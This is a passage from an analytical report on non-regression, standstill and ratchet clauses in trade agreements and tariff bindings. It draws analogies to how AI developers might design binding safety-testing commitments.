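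Such a race starts only if a country gains by undercutting the other. If repeal attracted just $5 million in orders, neither country would repeal its rules first, and for many exporters safety rules cost little compared with wages, materials and transport. But where undercutting is profitable, a country that promises on its own to keep its rules loses the orders. A treaty can prevent this by binding both countries at once. Binding competitors together would also meet Anthropic's objection to pausing alone. Some AI developers instead handle that problem with clauses that let them relax a safeguard if a rival goes without it.

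### From "should not" to "shall not"

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which took effect between Canada, Mexico and the United States in 1994, had a weak clause of this kind. In Article 1114(2), the three governments recognized that it was inappropriate to encourage investment by relaxing health, safety or environmental measures, and agreed that a government "should not" waive them to attract or keep an investor. A government that suspected another of doing so could ask for consultations, but the article provided no further step if they failed.

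The United States, five Central American countries and the Dominican Republic went further in CAFTA-DR, a trade agreement they signed in 2004. Article 16.2.1(a) forbids certain failures to enforce labour laws, using the words "shall not", and another party can take a breach to arbitration. Governments promised only to "strive" not to weaken the laws themselves, and no party can take a breach of that promise to arbitration. A government therefore faces less legal risk under the agreement if it repeals a labour law than if it fails to enforce it.

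The United Kingdom and the European Union closed this gap in their Trade and Cooperation Agreement of December 2020. Article 387, on labour and social standards, forbids each side from weakening or reducing its levels of protection, "in a manner affecting trade or investment between the Parties", below those in place when the Brexit transition period ended on 31 December 2020. Poor enforcement counts as weakening. Article 391 applies the same rule to environmental and climate protection.

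Both articles are standstill clauses because their baseline is a fixed date, although their heading is "Non-regression". Each side must "continue to strive" to raise its protection, but may reverse any improvement made since 2020. On climate, for example, the agreement sets the EU's baseline at a 40 per cent cut in emissions by 2030. The EU has since put a 55 per cent target into law, and it could return to 40 per cent without breaching article 391.

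The environmental baseline includes targets that were already in law at the end of 2020, even if their deadlines came later. The negotiators thus settled in advance whether a target counts before its deadline, a question on which the Belgian judges in the Brussels car case and the EPA in the PFAS dispute differ.

### What a complainant must prove

A government complaining under article 387 or 391 has to establish four things:

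| Part of the clause | What the complainant must show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| "Weaken or reduce" | The other side made its law worse or stopped enforcing it effectively | Poor enforcement consists of many small decisions, and the accused government holds most of the records |
| "Levels of protection" | Protection fell overall in a listed area, such as workplace health and safety | A gain elsewhere in the same area may offset the loss |
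| Below the level at the end of 2020 | Protection is lower than it was on that date | Later improvements don't count |
| "In a manner affecting trade or investment" | The weakening affected trade or investment between the UK and the EU | This takes evidence about costs and competition |

The word "overall" in the definition of protection moves the clause towards an outcome-level rule. Britain could repeal one safety regulation if others kept workplaces equally safe. The definition also counts British law in full, but on the EU side it counts only protection common to all member states. France could abandon its 35-hour standard week without putting the EU in breach, because the common European rule is a limit of 48 hours.

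A government accused of poor enforcement can answer that it used reasonable discretion or made a good-faith decision to spend its inspectors' time on more important labour laws. If consultations fail, an expert panel hears the complaint, outside the agreement's ordinary arbitration. If the losing government does nothing, the other may suspend some of its own trade obligations, for instance by charging tariffs.

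### The United States against Guatemala

The fullest ruling on the trade requirement comes from an older case under CAFTA-DR. American and Guatemalan unions complained to the US government in 2008 that Guatemala was not enforcing its labour laws. The United States asked for an arbitral panel in August 2011. According to *Wrong Turn for Workers’ Rights*, by the labour-rights group ILRF, this was the first labour case the United States had taken to dispute settlement under a trade agreement. The proceedings stopped while the two governments negotiated an enforcement plan, which they signed in 2013. The proceedings restarted in September 2014 after Guatemala had failed to carry out key parts of the plan.

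The panel published its ruling, *In the Matter of Guatemala* (2017), nine years after the unions had complained. The United States lost, although the panel found that Guatemala had failed to enforce its labour laws at eight worksites, affecting 74 workers. Employers had dismissed workers who were trying to form unions or bargain collectively. Labour courts had ordered remedies such as reinstatement and back pay, but the authorities had not made the employers comply.

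The two governments disagreed about the phrase "in a manner affecting trade". Guatemala argued that the United States had to show a change in prices or trade flows. The panel rejected this, partly because such a test would miss a race to the bottom. If Guatemalan factories save money by breaking the law, and factories in neighbouring countries cut wages to keep their customers, trade flows may not change. An employer may also keep the savings as profit, leaving prices unchanged.

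The United States argued that poor enforcement affected trade if it reduced an exporter's labour costs. The panel thought that under this reading almost any enforcement failure involving an exporter would be a breach, and the words "affecting trade" would add little.

Under the panel's intermediate test, poor enforcement affects trade if it gives "some competitive advantage" to an employer that exports to other CAFTA-DR countries or competes with imports from them. The complainant does not have to calculate the advantage, show that the employer is large or prove that the government intended to help it. A panel may infer the advantage from the circumstances, but it needs evidence that the effect was large and lasting enough to matter.

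Only one of the eight employers, the clothing manufacturer Avandia, met the test. In November 2006 it dismissed all nine provisional leaders of a new union, just after they had tried to start collective bargaining. A court ordered their reinstatement about a week later, but after nine months only two were back, in lesser jobs. The panel had no direct evidence of how this affected the other employees, but it inferred that Avandia had escaped the risk of a union for a substantial period and gained an advantage from that.

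The evidence about the other employers was weaker. Fribo, another clothing manufacturer, took back 15 dismissed workers after about three months, though seven never received their back pay. At Alianza, a third clothing manufacturer, the United States alleged more than 30 unlawful dismissals but proved one. It did not prove that Solesa, a rubber producer, exported to any CAFTA-DR country. The remaining four employers loaded and unloaded ships at the Port of Quetzal. The United States said their savings helped Guatemalan exporters, but it offered no evidence of how much exporters spent on these services or whether the four employers had passed on any savings.

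Article 16.2.1(a) also requires a "sustained or recurring course of action or inaction". The panel was willing to assume that the failures at all eight worksites formed such a course, but the United States had not shown that together they affected trade. The failure at Avandia did affect trade, but a single case was not recurring, and the panel had too little evidence to call it sustained. Because the same course of conduct has to meet both requirements, Guatemala had not breached the agreement.

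A second claim, about labour inspections, also failed. Most of the incidents had happened after August 2011, when the United States requested the panel, so they could not establish a breach. The panel found only one failure among the earlier incidents, when inspectors did not penalise Fribo for obstructing them in 2007.

The United States lost partly because of how it argued its case. It relied on particular workplaces, and cited UN and International Labour Organization reports of widespread violations only to rebut Guatemala's claims. The panel said that frequent and well-known failures to enforce the law might encourage other employers to break it, and so affect trade even if no single failure did. The United States might have won a broader case on that basis. But the most useful evidence on costs was in the employers' own accounts, and the panel had no power to make them disclose it.

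The 74 workers lost jobs or money that a court had said they were owed, yet because of the trade requirement this was not enough for a breach. The panel's reading fits an agreement about fair competition, but it makes the agreement an unreliable way to protect workers.

The US-Mexico-Canada Agreement, which replaced NAFTA in 2020, shifted the burden of proof to the accused government. Panels must presume that a failure affects trade or investment unless that government proves otherwise. A failure also counts as affecting trade or investment if it involves an industry whose goods are traded between the parties. This is close to the interpretation the United States argued for unsuccessfully in 2017. Article 387 of the EU-UK agreement has no such presumption, but it omits the words "sustained or recurring". A complainant with one serious case like Avandia would therefore have a better chance,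 provided it could show that the case brought protection below the 2020 level.

### Rebalancing without proof of fault

Under article 411 of the EU-UK agreement, either side can respond to a difference in standards without accusing the other of weakening its standards. The article, quoted in *A Few Quick Thoughts on the "Rebalancing" Provisions* (2020), recognises each side's right to set its own policies, but also that "significant divergences" can change the circumstances on which the deal was based. If such divergences cause "material impacts on trade or investment", the affected side may take rebalancing measures, such as tariffs. These must be strictly necessary and proportionate.

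Suppose the EU requires steelworks to install expensive new filters and Britain leaves its law alone. Britain has weakened nothing, so it has not breached article 391. But if many orders then move to British steelworks, the EU could put a tariff on their steel. Unlike the standstill clause, rebalancing therefore gives Britain some reason to keep up with European improvements. It also lets Britain weaken a rule if it accepts the resulting tariffs, so it works more like a charge for divergence than a one-way rule.

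The procedure is much faster than the Guatemala case. The two sides have 14 days to consult, after which the side facing the measures may ask for arbitration. The tribunal has 30 days from its formation to rule, and if it misses the deadline, the measures can begin. *The view from Brussels*, a commentary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills, suggests that the two sides created special mechanisms like this one because they saw disputes over fair competition as too political for a normal judicial process.

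A party using the mechanism between Britain and the EU does not have to prove fault, but it faces a heavier burden of proof on trade effects. *Standing the Test of Time*, an article on the mechanism, describes the test as narrow and as requiring strong evidence of significant harm. The Guatemala panel was able to infer an advantage for one clothing manufacturer without any figures, but a similar inference would hardly prove a material impact on trade between Britain and the EU.

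Article 411 of the EU-UK Trade and Cooperation Agreement also offers a more drastic response. After a wider review of the agreement's balance, either side may be able to end the trade provisions, and the aviation provisions would normally end on the same day.

### Use of the clauses up to late 2026

Neither Britain nor the EU appears to have formally invoked article 387, 391 or 411 by late November 2026. Their first arbitration under the agreement, decided in 2025, was over a measure that strengthened environmental protection. Britain had banned fishing for sandeels in its part of the North Sea to leave more food for seabirds, and the EU challenged the ban under the fisheries provisions, with limited success.

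The two sides have since moved towards a different solution in some areas. *The 'Goldilocks' reset of UK/EU relations* (Peers, 2026) describes agreements, reached at a summit that November, to bring back dynamic alignment, in which Britain changes its rules as EU law changes. Britain will follow EU food rules, and in return most animal and plant products will cross the border without certificates or checks from March 2028. The two carbon markets are to be linked from the same year, subject to a deal on tuition fees (The Irish Times, *What's in the EU-UK reset deal?*, 2026).

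Under dynamic alignment the baseline changes as EU law changes, and Britain must follow without anyone having to prove an effect on trade. British exporters benefit for as long as the arrangement lasts, which gives the government a continuing reason to comply. In return, Britain gives up some control, because its experts will help to shape new EU food laws but will have no vote on them. None of the three main deals covers employment standards in general, so article 387 still matters for those.

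### Whether the clauses deter anyone

A clause that works well may never produce a case, because ministers drop a plan once their lawyers warn that it could lead to tariffs. The Guatemala dispute offers some support for this idea, but neither it nor a South Korean case shows that a clause deters anyone before it is invoked, because in both another government had already started proceedings. Guatemala agreed to the enforcement plan and hired more labour inspectors while its dispute was under way, according to antidumping.vn's *Trade Dispute Panel Issues Ruling in US-Guatemala Labour Law Case*. South Korea ratified three international labour conventions in 2021, within months of losing a case to the EU, although the EU could not have imposed sanctions. That case concerned a promise to improve labour rights rather than a ban on weakening them.

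A clause of this kind in Britain's trade agreement with the EU may have put quieter pressure on British ministers. In 2022 the government proposed to let most remaining EU-derived law expire at the end of 2023 unless ministers chose to keep it. *Workers' rights commitments in the UK-EU Trade and Cooperation Agreement* (Ortino, 2022), written for the Trades Union Congress, had already given unions a legal analysis of how the agreement might protect employment rights. Ministers abandoned the automatic expiry in May 2023. But businesses and the House of Lords had also objected, and civil servants faced thousands of laws to review, so the clause may have made no difference.

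The evidence against the clauses is firmer. In the one labour case that tested the trade requirement in full, the complaining government proved that the other had left court orders unenforced at eight worksites, but still lost after nine years. Workers and environmental groups can't bring a claim themselves, so they have to persuade a government to do it, and that government may not want to damage relations over a modest loss of protection. A minister therefore risks little by weakening protection slightly or gradually. The clauses probably deter a large, open repeal in an industry that exports heavily, because the trade effect would be obvious and foreign competitors would press their own governments to act.

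AI developers could copy these clauses in an agreement not to weaken their safety frameworks, but they would do better to leave out the trade requirement. A company would need to know a rival's costs and release plans, which are usually secret, to prove that the rival gained an advantage by cutting its outside tests. The cut could also endanger the public even if it won the rival no customers.

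## Trade and investment treaties that lock in liberalization automatically

Many trade agreements protect foreign companies' access to a market more strictly than they protect workers or the environment. Under an *automatic ratchet*, a government that opens a sector to foreign companies further than it had promised can't later undo the change, even if nobody had asked for it. By contrast, the EU-UK clauses on labour and environmental standards let each side reverse any improvement it has made since 2020.

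The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), which eleven countries signed in 2018, contains a well-known ratchet. The CPTPP keeps most of the text of the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), an earlier treaty that the United States had abandoned.

### Negative lists and non-conforming measures

A treaty can open trade in services in two ways. With a *positive list*, each government names the sectors it will open and remains free to restrict the rest. With a *negative list*, the treaty's duties apply to every sector it covers, except where a government has listed an exception. Most exceptions are existing laws that conflict with those duties. Trade lawyers call these laws *non-conforming measures*. According to the Asian Trade Centre's *Initial TPP Impressions*, governments list the laws that they know break the rules and that they don't intend to change,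 and the other parties negotiate over each list.

The two methods differ most in how they treat unlisted services, which stay closed under a positive list but are open under a negative one. Mondaq's *Vietnam's Commitments On Trade In Services Under The TPP* uses education as an example. Vietnam listed certain fields, so investors from other TPP countries could enter any field it had not listed, subject to its other reservations.

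The services chapter in Global Affairs Canada's *Consolidated TPP Text* contains four main duties. A government must treat foreign suppliers no worse than its own (*national treatment*) or those of any other country. It may not limit the number of suppliers or require a foreign supplier to open a local office. A cap on foreign ownership violates national treatment because a local investor may own the whole company.

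Vietnam listed such a cap for companies that run electronic games, according to the text in the World Trade Institute's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP)* (2018). Foreigners could own at most 49 per cent of these companies, and Vietnam had to raise the cap to 51 per cent within two years of the agreement taking effect. Because the entry itself scheduled this increase, it rules out the kind of dispute that arose over the Brussels car ban.

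### How the ratchet works

Article 10.7 exempts listed measures from the four duties, and article 9.12 does the same for investment. An amended measure stays exempt only to the extent that it complies with the duties at least as well as it did "immediately before the amendment".

Suppose a country caps foreign ownership of its telephone companies at 49 per cent when a treaty takes effect, and has listed the cap as exempt from the treaty's duty of national treatment. Two years later the government raises the cap to 70 per cent. A new government then wants to lower it to 60 per cent. A standstill allows this because the baseline is still 49 per cent. Under a ratchet, the baseline has moved to 70 per cent, so a cap of 60 per cent loses its exemption and breaches the duty.

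In environmental law terms, this is a non-regression rule that protects each measure separately. The government can't justify the lower cap by pointing out that it has since opened its ports to foreign investors. Under the EU-UK clauses, by contrast, a gain elsewhere in the same area of protection may offset a loss. Article 10.7 also has no retrogression test, so the government can't use it to justify reversing a reform that turned out badly. General exceptions elsewhere in the treaty do cover some services measures, such as those needed to protect health.

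Enforcement differs between the two chapters. A footnote in DFAT's *Cross-Border Trade in Services*, the Australian government's copy of the text, rules out claims by foreign investors under the services chapter, so a company has to persuade its own government to complain. Under the investment chapter, a foreign investor can take the host government to arbitration directly. A minister who lowers an ownership cap therefore risks a claim from an investor who has money at stake and no diplomatic reason to drop it.

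The ratchet also appears outside the Pacific. The investment chapter of the trade agreement between the EU and Canada uses nearly the same wording, according to Lewik's *Reservations and exceptions*.

### How governments keep room for later

The simplest protection against the ratchet is a broad reservation. The CPTPP has two lists of exceptions, and the ratchet applies only to the first, which covers existing measures. In the second, Annex II, a government names whole sectors or activities in which it may adopt new restrictions as well as keep old ones. In a typical entry, from the WTO Center's *Annex II Vietnam*, Vietnam "reserves the right to adopt or maintain any measure" on a subject. If the telephone companies were in Annex II, the government could raise the cap to 70 per cent, lower it to 60 and later ban foreign owners altogether.

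The EU-Canada agreement limits this freedom somewhat. Even in a sector it has reserved, a government may not use nationality as grounds for forcing the other side's investors to sell investments they already own.

Governments also leave some subjects out of the services chapter entirely. It doesn't apply to subsidies, government procurement, most air transport, or services that a state supplies non-commercially and without competitors. Financial services have their own chapter.

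Vietnam negotiated a third kind of protection, a delay in the ratchet. For its first three years in the agreement, until January 2022, Annex 10-C held it to a standstill instead. Vietnam could open a service further and then restrict it again, as long as the new rules were no more restrictive than its laws on the day the agreement took effect. But it had to give the other governments 90 days' notice before restricting a service again, and it couldn't take a benefit away from a foreign supplier that had already acted in reliance on it. For example, if a foreign design firm had opened a studio under the looser rules, Vietnam could close the sector to newcomers but not to that firm.

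An AI industry agreement could use the same structure. The signatories would accept a common set of safeguards for all their models, and each would list reservations for any models or safeguards where it couldn't yet comply. A company could later remove reservations but not add them, and any new type of model would be covered from the start. The trade record suggests that companies would then bargain hard for reservations like those in Annex II, such as a right to adopt any policy on models they use only internally. Outsiders would need to read the reservations to tell how much the ratchet protected.

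### Whether the ratchet discourages trial reforms

A government that is unsure whether foreign competition would improve its private clinics might want to open the sector for a two-year trial. Under a ratchet, it couldn't close the sector again if the results were poor, so it may decide not to open it at all.

Hard evidence of this is scarce, partly because reforms that ministers never attempted leave no record. The closest available evidence is Vietnam's transition period. Its negotiators evidently thought it worth asking for three years in which reforms could be reversed, and the other governments accepted that the ratchet might be difficult for a newcomer to this kind of treaty. But the annex names no other country, so the rest accepted the ratchet from the first day. The annex also doesn't show how Vietnam used those three years. A researcher could compare how many restrictions it loosened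 before and after January 2022, though the pandemic would make the results harder to interpret.

Governments' choices between types of list also provide some evidence. The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, an Asian trade agreement signed in 2020, provides for both positive and negative lists, according to the text published by Thu Vien Phap Luat (2020), a Vietnamese legal database. Some governments evidently preferred not to begin with a negative list. They may have feared being locked in, but a negative list is also harder to write, since officials have to find every law that breaks the rules before the treaty takes effect.

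The broad reservations limit the damage, because a government can still experiment in any sector it put in Annex II. Experiments are most at risk in sectors where it listed only its current law, perhaps because its partners insisted or because it didn't foresee wanting to try something else.

### Binding overhang in tariffs

The World Trade Organization (WTO) rules on tariffs, the taxes on imported goods, have no ratchet. Each member negotiates a *bound rate*, the highest tariff it may charge on a product. Suppose a country binds its tariff on bicycles at 40 per cent but charges 10 per cent. The 30-percentage-point difference is its *binding overhang*. The country can raise the tariff to 40 per cent without breaking its commitment, and if it cuts the tariff to 5 per cent, the bound rate stays at 40 per cent.

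Some members have very large overhangs and others have none. The table gives all-product averages from WTO, ITC and UNCTAD's *World Tariff Profiles 2025* (2025), with applied rates for 2024.

| Member | Average bound rate (%) | Average applied rate (%) | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | 41.9 | 6.7 | 35.2 |
| India | 50.8 | 16.2 | 34.6 |
| Brazil | 31.4 | 12.0 | 19.4 |
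| European Union | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |

The figure for India is only a rough guide, because India has bound its tariffs in about 74 per cent of product categories and has no ceiling in the others.

India's average applied tariff fell from 18.1 per cent in 2022 to 16.2 per cent in 2024, while its average bound tariff did not change. Under a ratchet, each cut would also have lowered the bound rate, which is the legal maximum. The United States Trade Representative complains that the gap between applied and bound rates lets India change its tariffs at any time and creates great uncertainty for exporters, according to Bizz Buzz's *US report flags high import duties, non-tariff barriers in India* (2026). India replies that its tariffs comply with WTO rules. Both can be right, because those rules let a member change its tariffs as long as they stay within the bound rates.

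A tight ceiling doesn't guarantee low tariffs either. In 2024 the United States had an average bound rate of 3.4 per cent and an average applied rate of 3.3 per cent. It has since added duties that bring the total on many European goods up to 10 per cent. Business Today's *US Effective Tariff Rate Falls To 7.4% On Latest Tariffs* (2026) reports that the rating agency Fitch estimates the overall effective US rate at 7.4 per cent. Fitch's measure isn't comparable with a simple average across products, but a 10 per cent duty on a product bound at 3 per cent is above the ceiling.

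### Why governments leave a gap

A country that charges a 10 per cent tariff could bind it at 10 per cent, but governments often set this ceiling, the bound rate, above the tariff they charge. Just after the WTO agreement took effect in 1995, applied tariffs were below the bound rate for 69 per cent of product categories, according to *Tariff binding and overhang* (Beshkar, Bond and Rho, 2015). The paper explains this as a trade-off between discipline and flexibility. A lower ceiling protects foreign exporters better, but it leaves the importing government less able to respond when its own producers struggle and press for help.

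Their model has three quantities. Political pressure, θ, is the extra weight a government gives to the profits of its own producers. Market power, ω, measures how far its tariff forces foreign exporters to lower their prices. The third, η, measures how much harm a tariff does to the country's own economy for each dollar it transfers to producers. The tariff a government wants for itself, and the tariff that is best for both governments together, are then:

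- wanted tariff = (ωη + θ) / (η − θ)
- jointly best tariff = θ / (η − θ)

The importing government always wants a higher tariff when ω is above zero, because it ignores the loss to foreign exporters. In the next table, η is 2, the ceiling is 25 per cent, and the other values are invented.

| Importing country | Political pressure | Wanted tariff | Jointly best tariff | Tariff under a 25% ceiling |
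|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (ω = 0.1) | None (θ = 0) | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Small (ω = 0.1) | Strong (θ = 0.4) | 37.5% | 25% | 25% |
| Large (ω = 0.3) | None (θ = 0) | 30% | 0% | 25% |
| Large (ω = 0.3) | Strong (θ = 0.4) | 62.5% | 25% | 25% |

Ideally, the treaty would require a tariff of 0 per cent in quiet times and allow 25 per cent under strong pressure. But only the government knows how much pressure it faces, and it has a reason to exaggerate. A tariff ceiling doesn't rely on the government's honesty. In quiet times, the small country sets its tariff 15 points below the ceiling (a gap called the overhang), and it raises the tariff to the ceiling when pressure increases. The large country charges the maximum in both cases. Flexibility for a large country therefore mostly harms foreigners, so the best agreement gives it a lower ceiling.

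The data fit this prediction fairly well. Beshkar and colleagues examined 2007 data on more than 400,000 tariffs in 108 WTO members. Tariffs set exactly at the ceiling, or bound rate, made up 15 per cent of the total but covered 51 per cent of imports, because large importers leave little gap between their bound rates and the tariffs they apply. A country's bound rate on a product tended to be lower when its share of world imports of that product was higher. Politically unstable countries, which presumably value flexibility more, had higher bound rates.

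*The Theory of Optimal Delegation with an Application to Tariff Caps* (Amador and Bagwell, 2013) compares a simple tariff ceiling with every other set of permitted tariffs, including schemes that let a government charge more only after wasteful paperwork. In the paper's standard model, the ceiling is the best choice if strong political pressure for protection is at least as likely as weak pressure, and also under some other conditions. The best possible agreement will then sometimes have overhang, because a government under little pressure charges less than the ceiling allows.

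Two of their assumptions matter a good deal. The first is that governments can't pay each other for the right to charge higher tariffs. If they could do so cheaply, they could improve on a ceiling. The second is that the "best" agreement is the one that best serves the governments' own aims, which include pleasing domestic producers, so a shopper who pays 25 per cent more for a bicycle may not consider it the best.

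Overhang can also result from domestic politics rather than good design. Lake and Linask (2015), in *Domestic political competition and binding overhang in developing countries*, attribute tariff movements below the ceiling to governments granting concessions to exporters or import-competing producers, depending on which group threatens to lobby. Bargaining power probably matters too. Countries that joined the WTO after its founding have lower bound rates than similar founding members, perhaps because existing members could demand more from an applicant.

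Escape clauses also provide flexibility, by letting a government exceed its ceiling if it shows good reason. Beshkar and Bond (2017) compare them with overhang. The best agreement has a tight ceiling and an escape clause if others can easily check the reason, but leaves some overhang if checking is difficult. An AI company that wants to shorten its outside tests because the only qualified laboratory has closed can easily prove this, so an escape clause would be enough. If its reason is a confidential estimate of what its next model can do, outsiders can hardly check it, and the company has a stronger case for a looser promise at the start.

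### What a loose ceiling is worth

If a country charges a tariff of only 10 per cent, exporters may doubt that its offer to lower its bound rate, the maximum it may charge, from 40 per cent to 30 is worth anything. Amador and Bagwell (2010), in *On the Optimality of Tariff Caps*, note that this causes tension in negotiations.

A tariff ceiling limits the worst case. Suppose a government normally charges a tariff of 10 per cent, but each year there is a one in ten chance of a political crisis in which it raises the tariff as far as it can. With no ceiling it would charge 100 per cent in a crisis, so an exporter should expect an average tariff of 19 per cent. A ceiling of 40 per cent reduces this average to 13 per cent, and a ceiling of 20 per cent reduces it to 11 per cent. The exporter benefits from a lower ceiling even in years when the tariff stays at 10 per cent.

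Beshkar and colleagues summarise several studies that reach similar conclusions with more careful models. In one of these, Sala and colleagues find that a ceiling above the applied rate leads more firms to start exporting but doesn't make existing exporters sell more. A firm that has to pay for a new sales office before it earns anything cares about the worst case, which the ceiling limits.

A loose ceiling still gives much weaker protection than a tight one. Bouët and Laborde, cited by Amador and Bagwell, estimate with a simulation that world trade would fall by 9.9 per cent if the major economies raised their tariffs to their bound rates, as their bindings allow. Subramanian and Wei found in 2007 that joining the WTO substantially increased imports only for developed countries. Beshkar and colleagues think loose ceilings may be part of the reason, because smaller importers received more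 flexibility and so opened their markets less.

A similar gap can arise in services when a government is more open in practice than it has promised, but it is harder to measure because licensing rules and ownership caps aren't percentage taxes. A negative list with a ratchet removes most of this gap, since governments list their current laws and every later opening becomes the new limit. The gap remains in the sectors reserved in Annex II, where a government can be open in practice while promising almost nothing.

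## Why one-way rules can lower first commitments: theory and experiments

Vietnam asked for three years in which it could still reverse its reforms, and many governments keep their legal tariff ceilings far above the tariffs they charge. Economists had already studied this kind of caution in Soviet factories. They have since modelled and tested it in laboratories, where they can run the same game with and without a one-way rule.

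### The ratchet effect in Soviet planning

Soviet planners gave each factory an output target and rewarded its manager for reaching or beating it. *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* (Bhaskar) explains that a factory that did so got a higher target in later years. A manager who could make 120 tractors against a target of 100 therefore had a reason to make only 102. This tendency to hold back performance now to avoid higher demands later is called the *ratchet effect*. The term describes a kind of behaviour, not a ratchet rule. *The Ratchet Effect in Social Dilemmas* (Gallier and Sturm, 2020) traces the related term "ratchet principle" to Joseph Berliner's 1957 book on Soviet managers.

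Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modelled the manager's choice as a trade-off between a bonus now and harder targets later. Suppose the manager earns a bonus b for each tractor above the target. Each year, planners close a fraction λ of the gap between the target and what the factory made. If the manager discounts future money at a rate r per year, an extra tractor is worth

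b / (1 + λ/r)

If λ = 0.4 and r = 0.1, one extra tractor this year raises next year's target by 0.4 tractors. If output then returns to normal, the target is still 0.24 higher the year after and 0.144 higher the year after that. Discounted at 10 per cent a year, the lost bonuses add up to 0.8b, so the manager keeps a fifth of the original bonus. A manager who expects a transfer soon might discount at 40 per cent, and would keep half.

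### What hidden ability adds

In this calculation the planner follows a fixed formula. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985), in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, studied a planner who learns from the firm's output and then revises the scheme. The firm knows better than the planner what it can produce, and the planner can't make a binding promise about how it will revise the scheme.

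Suppose a factory can make either 100 or 60 tractors a year with normal effort, and only its manager knows which. If it makes 100, the planner will demand 100 from then on. A capable factory that makes 60 looks like a weak one and can work with less than normal effort for years. To get it to reveal its capacity, the planner would have to pay it enough in the first year to make up for losing those easier years.

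A payment that large could also lead a weak factory to strain to make 100 tractors for one year, collect the payment and quit. Laffont and Tirole allowed for this in the 1988 version of their model by letting the agent, here the factory, reject the second year's terms and leave. In *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (1985), they found that no first-period scheme gets agents of every ability to reveal how able they are. Many of them perform alike, so the planner can't tell them apart.

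A Japanese energy-efficiency rule created a similar incentive. Regulators required televisions sold in a target year to be at least as efficient as the best one sold in an earlier year. Gallier and Sturm cite field research by Amano and Ohashi, who found that manufacturers held back on efficiency so that they could keep selling less efficient models. AI developers would have the same reason to hold back if a regulator turned the best current safety practice into next year's minimum.

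In all these cases, someone else observes a party's performance and then demands more. A company under a non-regression rule is instead bound by its own promise. It may hold back even if it has no secrets, because it doesn't know how hard the promise will be to keep later. A planner could remove the manager's reason to hide by credibly promising never to raise the target, whereas the company is cautious because its promise is binding.

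### A party bound by its own promise

Suppose a company promises x weeks of outside testing for each new model. Each week is worth 10 to the company in safety and public trust. The cost of x weeks is kx²/2, so every extra week costs more than the one before. The company's payoff in one period is

10x − kx²/2

The best choice is x = 10/k, where another week would cost as much as it brings in. k is currently 1, so the company prefers ten weeks. In the next period, k is equally likely to stay at 1 or rise to 4, perhaps because testing new models requires scarcer experts. If k is 4, the company prefers 2.5 weeks.

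If the company can revise its promise freely, it can pledge 10 weeks without considering the future. Later it either keeps the pledge at 10 weeks or lowers it to 2.5, for an average of 6.25.

Now suppose it can never lower the pledge. If k stays at 1, it will test for ten weeks later, whatever it pledged at the start. If k rises to 4, it will be stuck with its first pledge. Adding a week to that pledge brings in 10 − x now and, with a probability of one half, 10 − 4x later, which is a loss once x is above 2.5. The expected gain is

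(10 − x) + ½(10 − 4x) = 15 − 3x

This is zero at x = 5, so the company pledges five weeks. Its average testing in the later period rises from 6.25 weeks to 7.5, because it does ten weeks half the time and five weeks otherwise. But its testing in the first period falls from ten weeks to five, and its expected total over both periods falls from 16.25 weeks to 12.5.

The rule reduces testing by five weeks now and adds 1.25 weeks later. An outsider who cares only about testing should therefore favor the rule if a week of later testing is worth more than four weeks now, which could be true if later models are far more dangerous.

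A longer future makes the company more cautious. If the new value of k lasts for four periods instead of one, the best first pledge under the rule falls to about 3.3 weeks, because the company would bear the loss from a mistake four times. The expected total is then 30 weeks with the rule and 35 without it.

Karnofsky described this kind of caution when he said he would have designed a less ambitious first policy. But in the example, the company can choose any starting point. If a law required at least eight weeks from the start, the company could not respond to the one-way rule by pledging five.

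### Good and bad reasons to loosen

An exception for real hardship solves the problem of the low first pledge. Suppose the company may cut its tests to 2.5 weeks if an independent auditor confirms that k has risen to 4. It can then safely pledge ten weeks now. Later testing averages 6.25 weeks, the same as under free revision, because this company would loosen its pledge only for a good reason.

The exception works only if someone can check k. If nobody can, whoever enforces the rule has to either accept every claim of hardship, which lets the company loosen its pledge whenever it likes, or reject every claim, which brings back the absolute rule and the five-week pledge.

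So far the company has had no reason to lie, since it wants ten weeks whenever k is 1. But suppose its future managers will be under so much pressure to release models quickly that they would drop outside testing altogether, whatever the testing cost. Today's board still values each week at 10 and chooses the first pledge with these managers in mind. The table compares this case with one where careful managers share the board's values. All figures are weeks of testing.

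| Rule | First pledge, careful managers later | Average later testing | First pledge, tempted managers later | Average later testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free revision | 10 | 6.25 | 10 | 0 |
| No loosening ever | 5 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Cut to 2.5 if an auditor confirms k = 4 | 10 | 6.25 | 10 | 6.25 |
| Cut to 2.5 on the company's word | 10 | 6.25 | 10 | 2.5 |

If the board is certain that tempted managers will take over, it prefers the absolute rule to free revision. Its expected payoff over both periods, measured by its own values, is about 57 with the rule and 50 without it. If the board is unsure which kind of manager will take over, it prefers the rule only when the chance of tempted managers is above about 73 per cent. Below that, free revision gives a higher payoff and more testing in total.

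The audited exception does at least as well as free revision when managers are careful and much better when they are tempted. But the rule has to state the 2.5-week minimum in advance, because tempted managers who could prove real hardship would otherwise use the exception to cut testing to zero. The Clean Water Act sets a similar minimum for its exceptions.

An exception that relies on the company's word lets tempted managers lie, but it still leads to 12.5 weeks over the two periods, against 11.4 under the absolute rule. The company starts at ten weeks, and the minimum of 2.5 still applies when managers lie. The exception does better only if real hardship is common. If the chance that k rises to 4 is only one in ten, a board that expects tempted managers would pledge 8.7 weeks under the absolute rule. The managers would have to keep that level, for a total of 17.4 weeks, while the exception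 would still lead to 12.5.

An absolute rule therefore suits promises that are unlikely to become very burdensome for legitimate reasons, such as a promise to publish test results. It is much less suitable for a promise to test for a fixed number of weeks if nobody knows how hard the next model will be to test.

### Experiments with workers

Most laboratory tests of the ratchet effect have put people in the position of the Soviet manager. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports a multi-period game in which workers knew something about themselves that firms did not. When workers expected firms to respond to high output with tougher requirements or lower pay, they held back output substantially. Labour market competition nearly eliminated the effect.

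This result is encouraging for industries with many rivals, but it may not apply to AI safety. A capable worker with several possible employers can gain by showing their ability. A developer gains similarly from a strong safety promise only if customers, recruits or investors reward it. If they mainly reward faster releases, competition could lead the developer to promise less.

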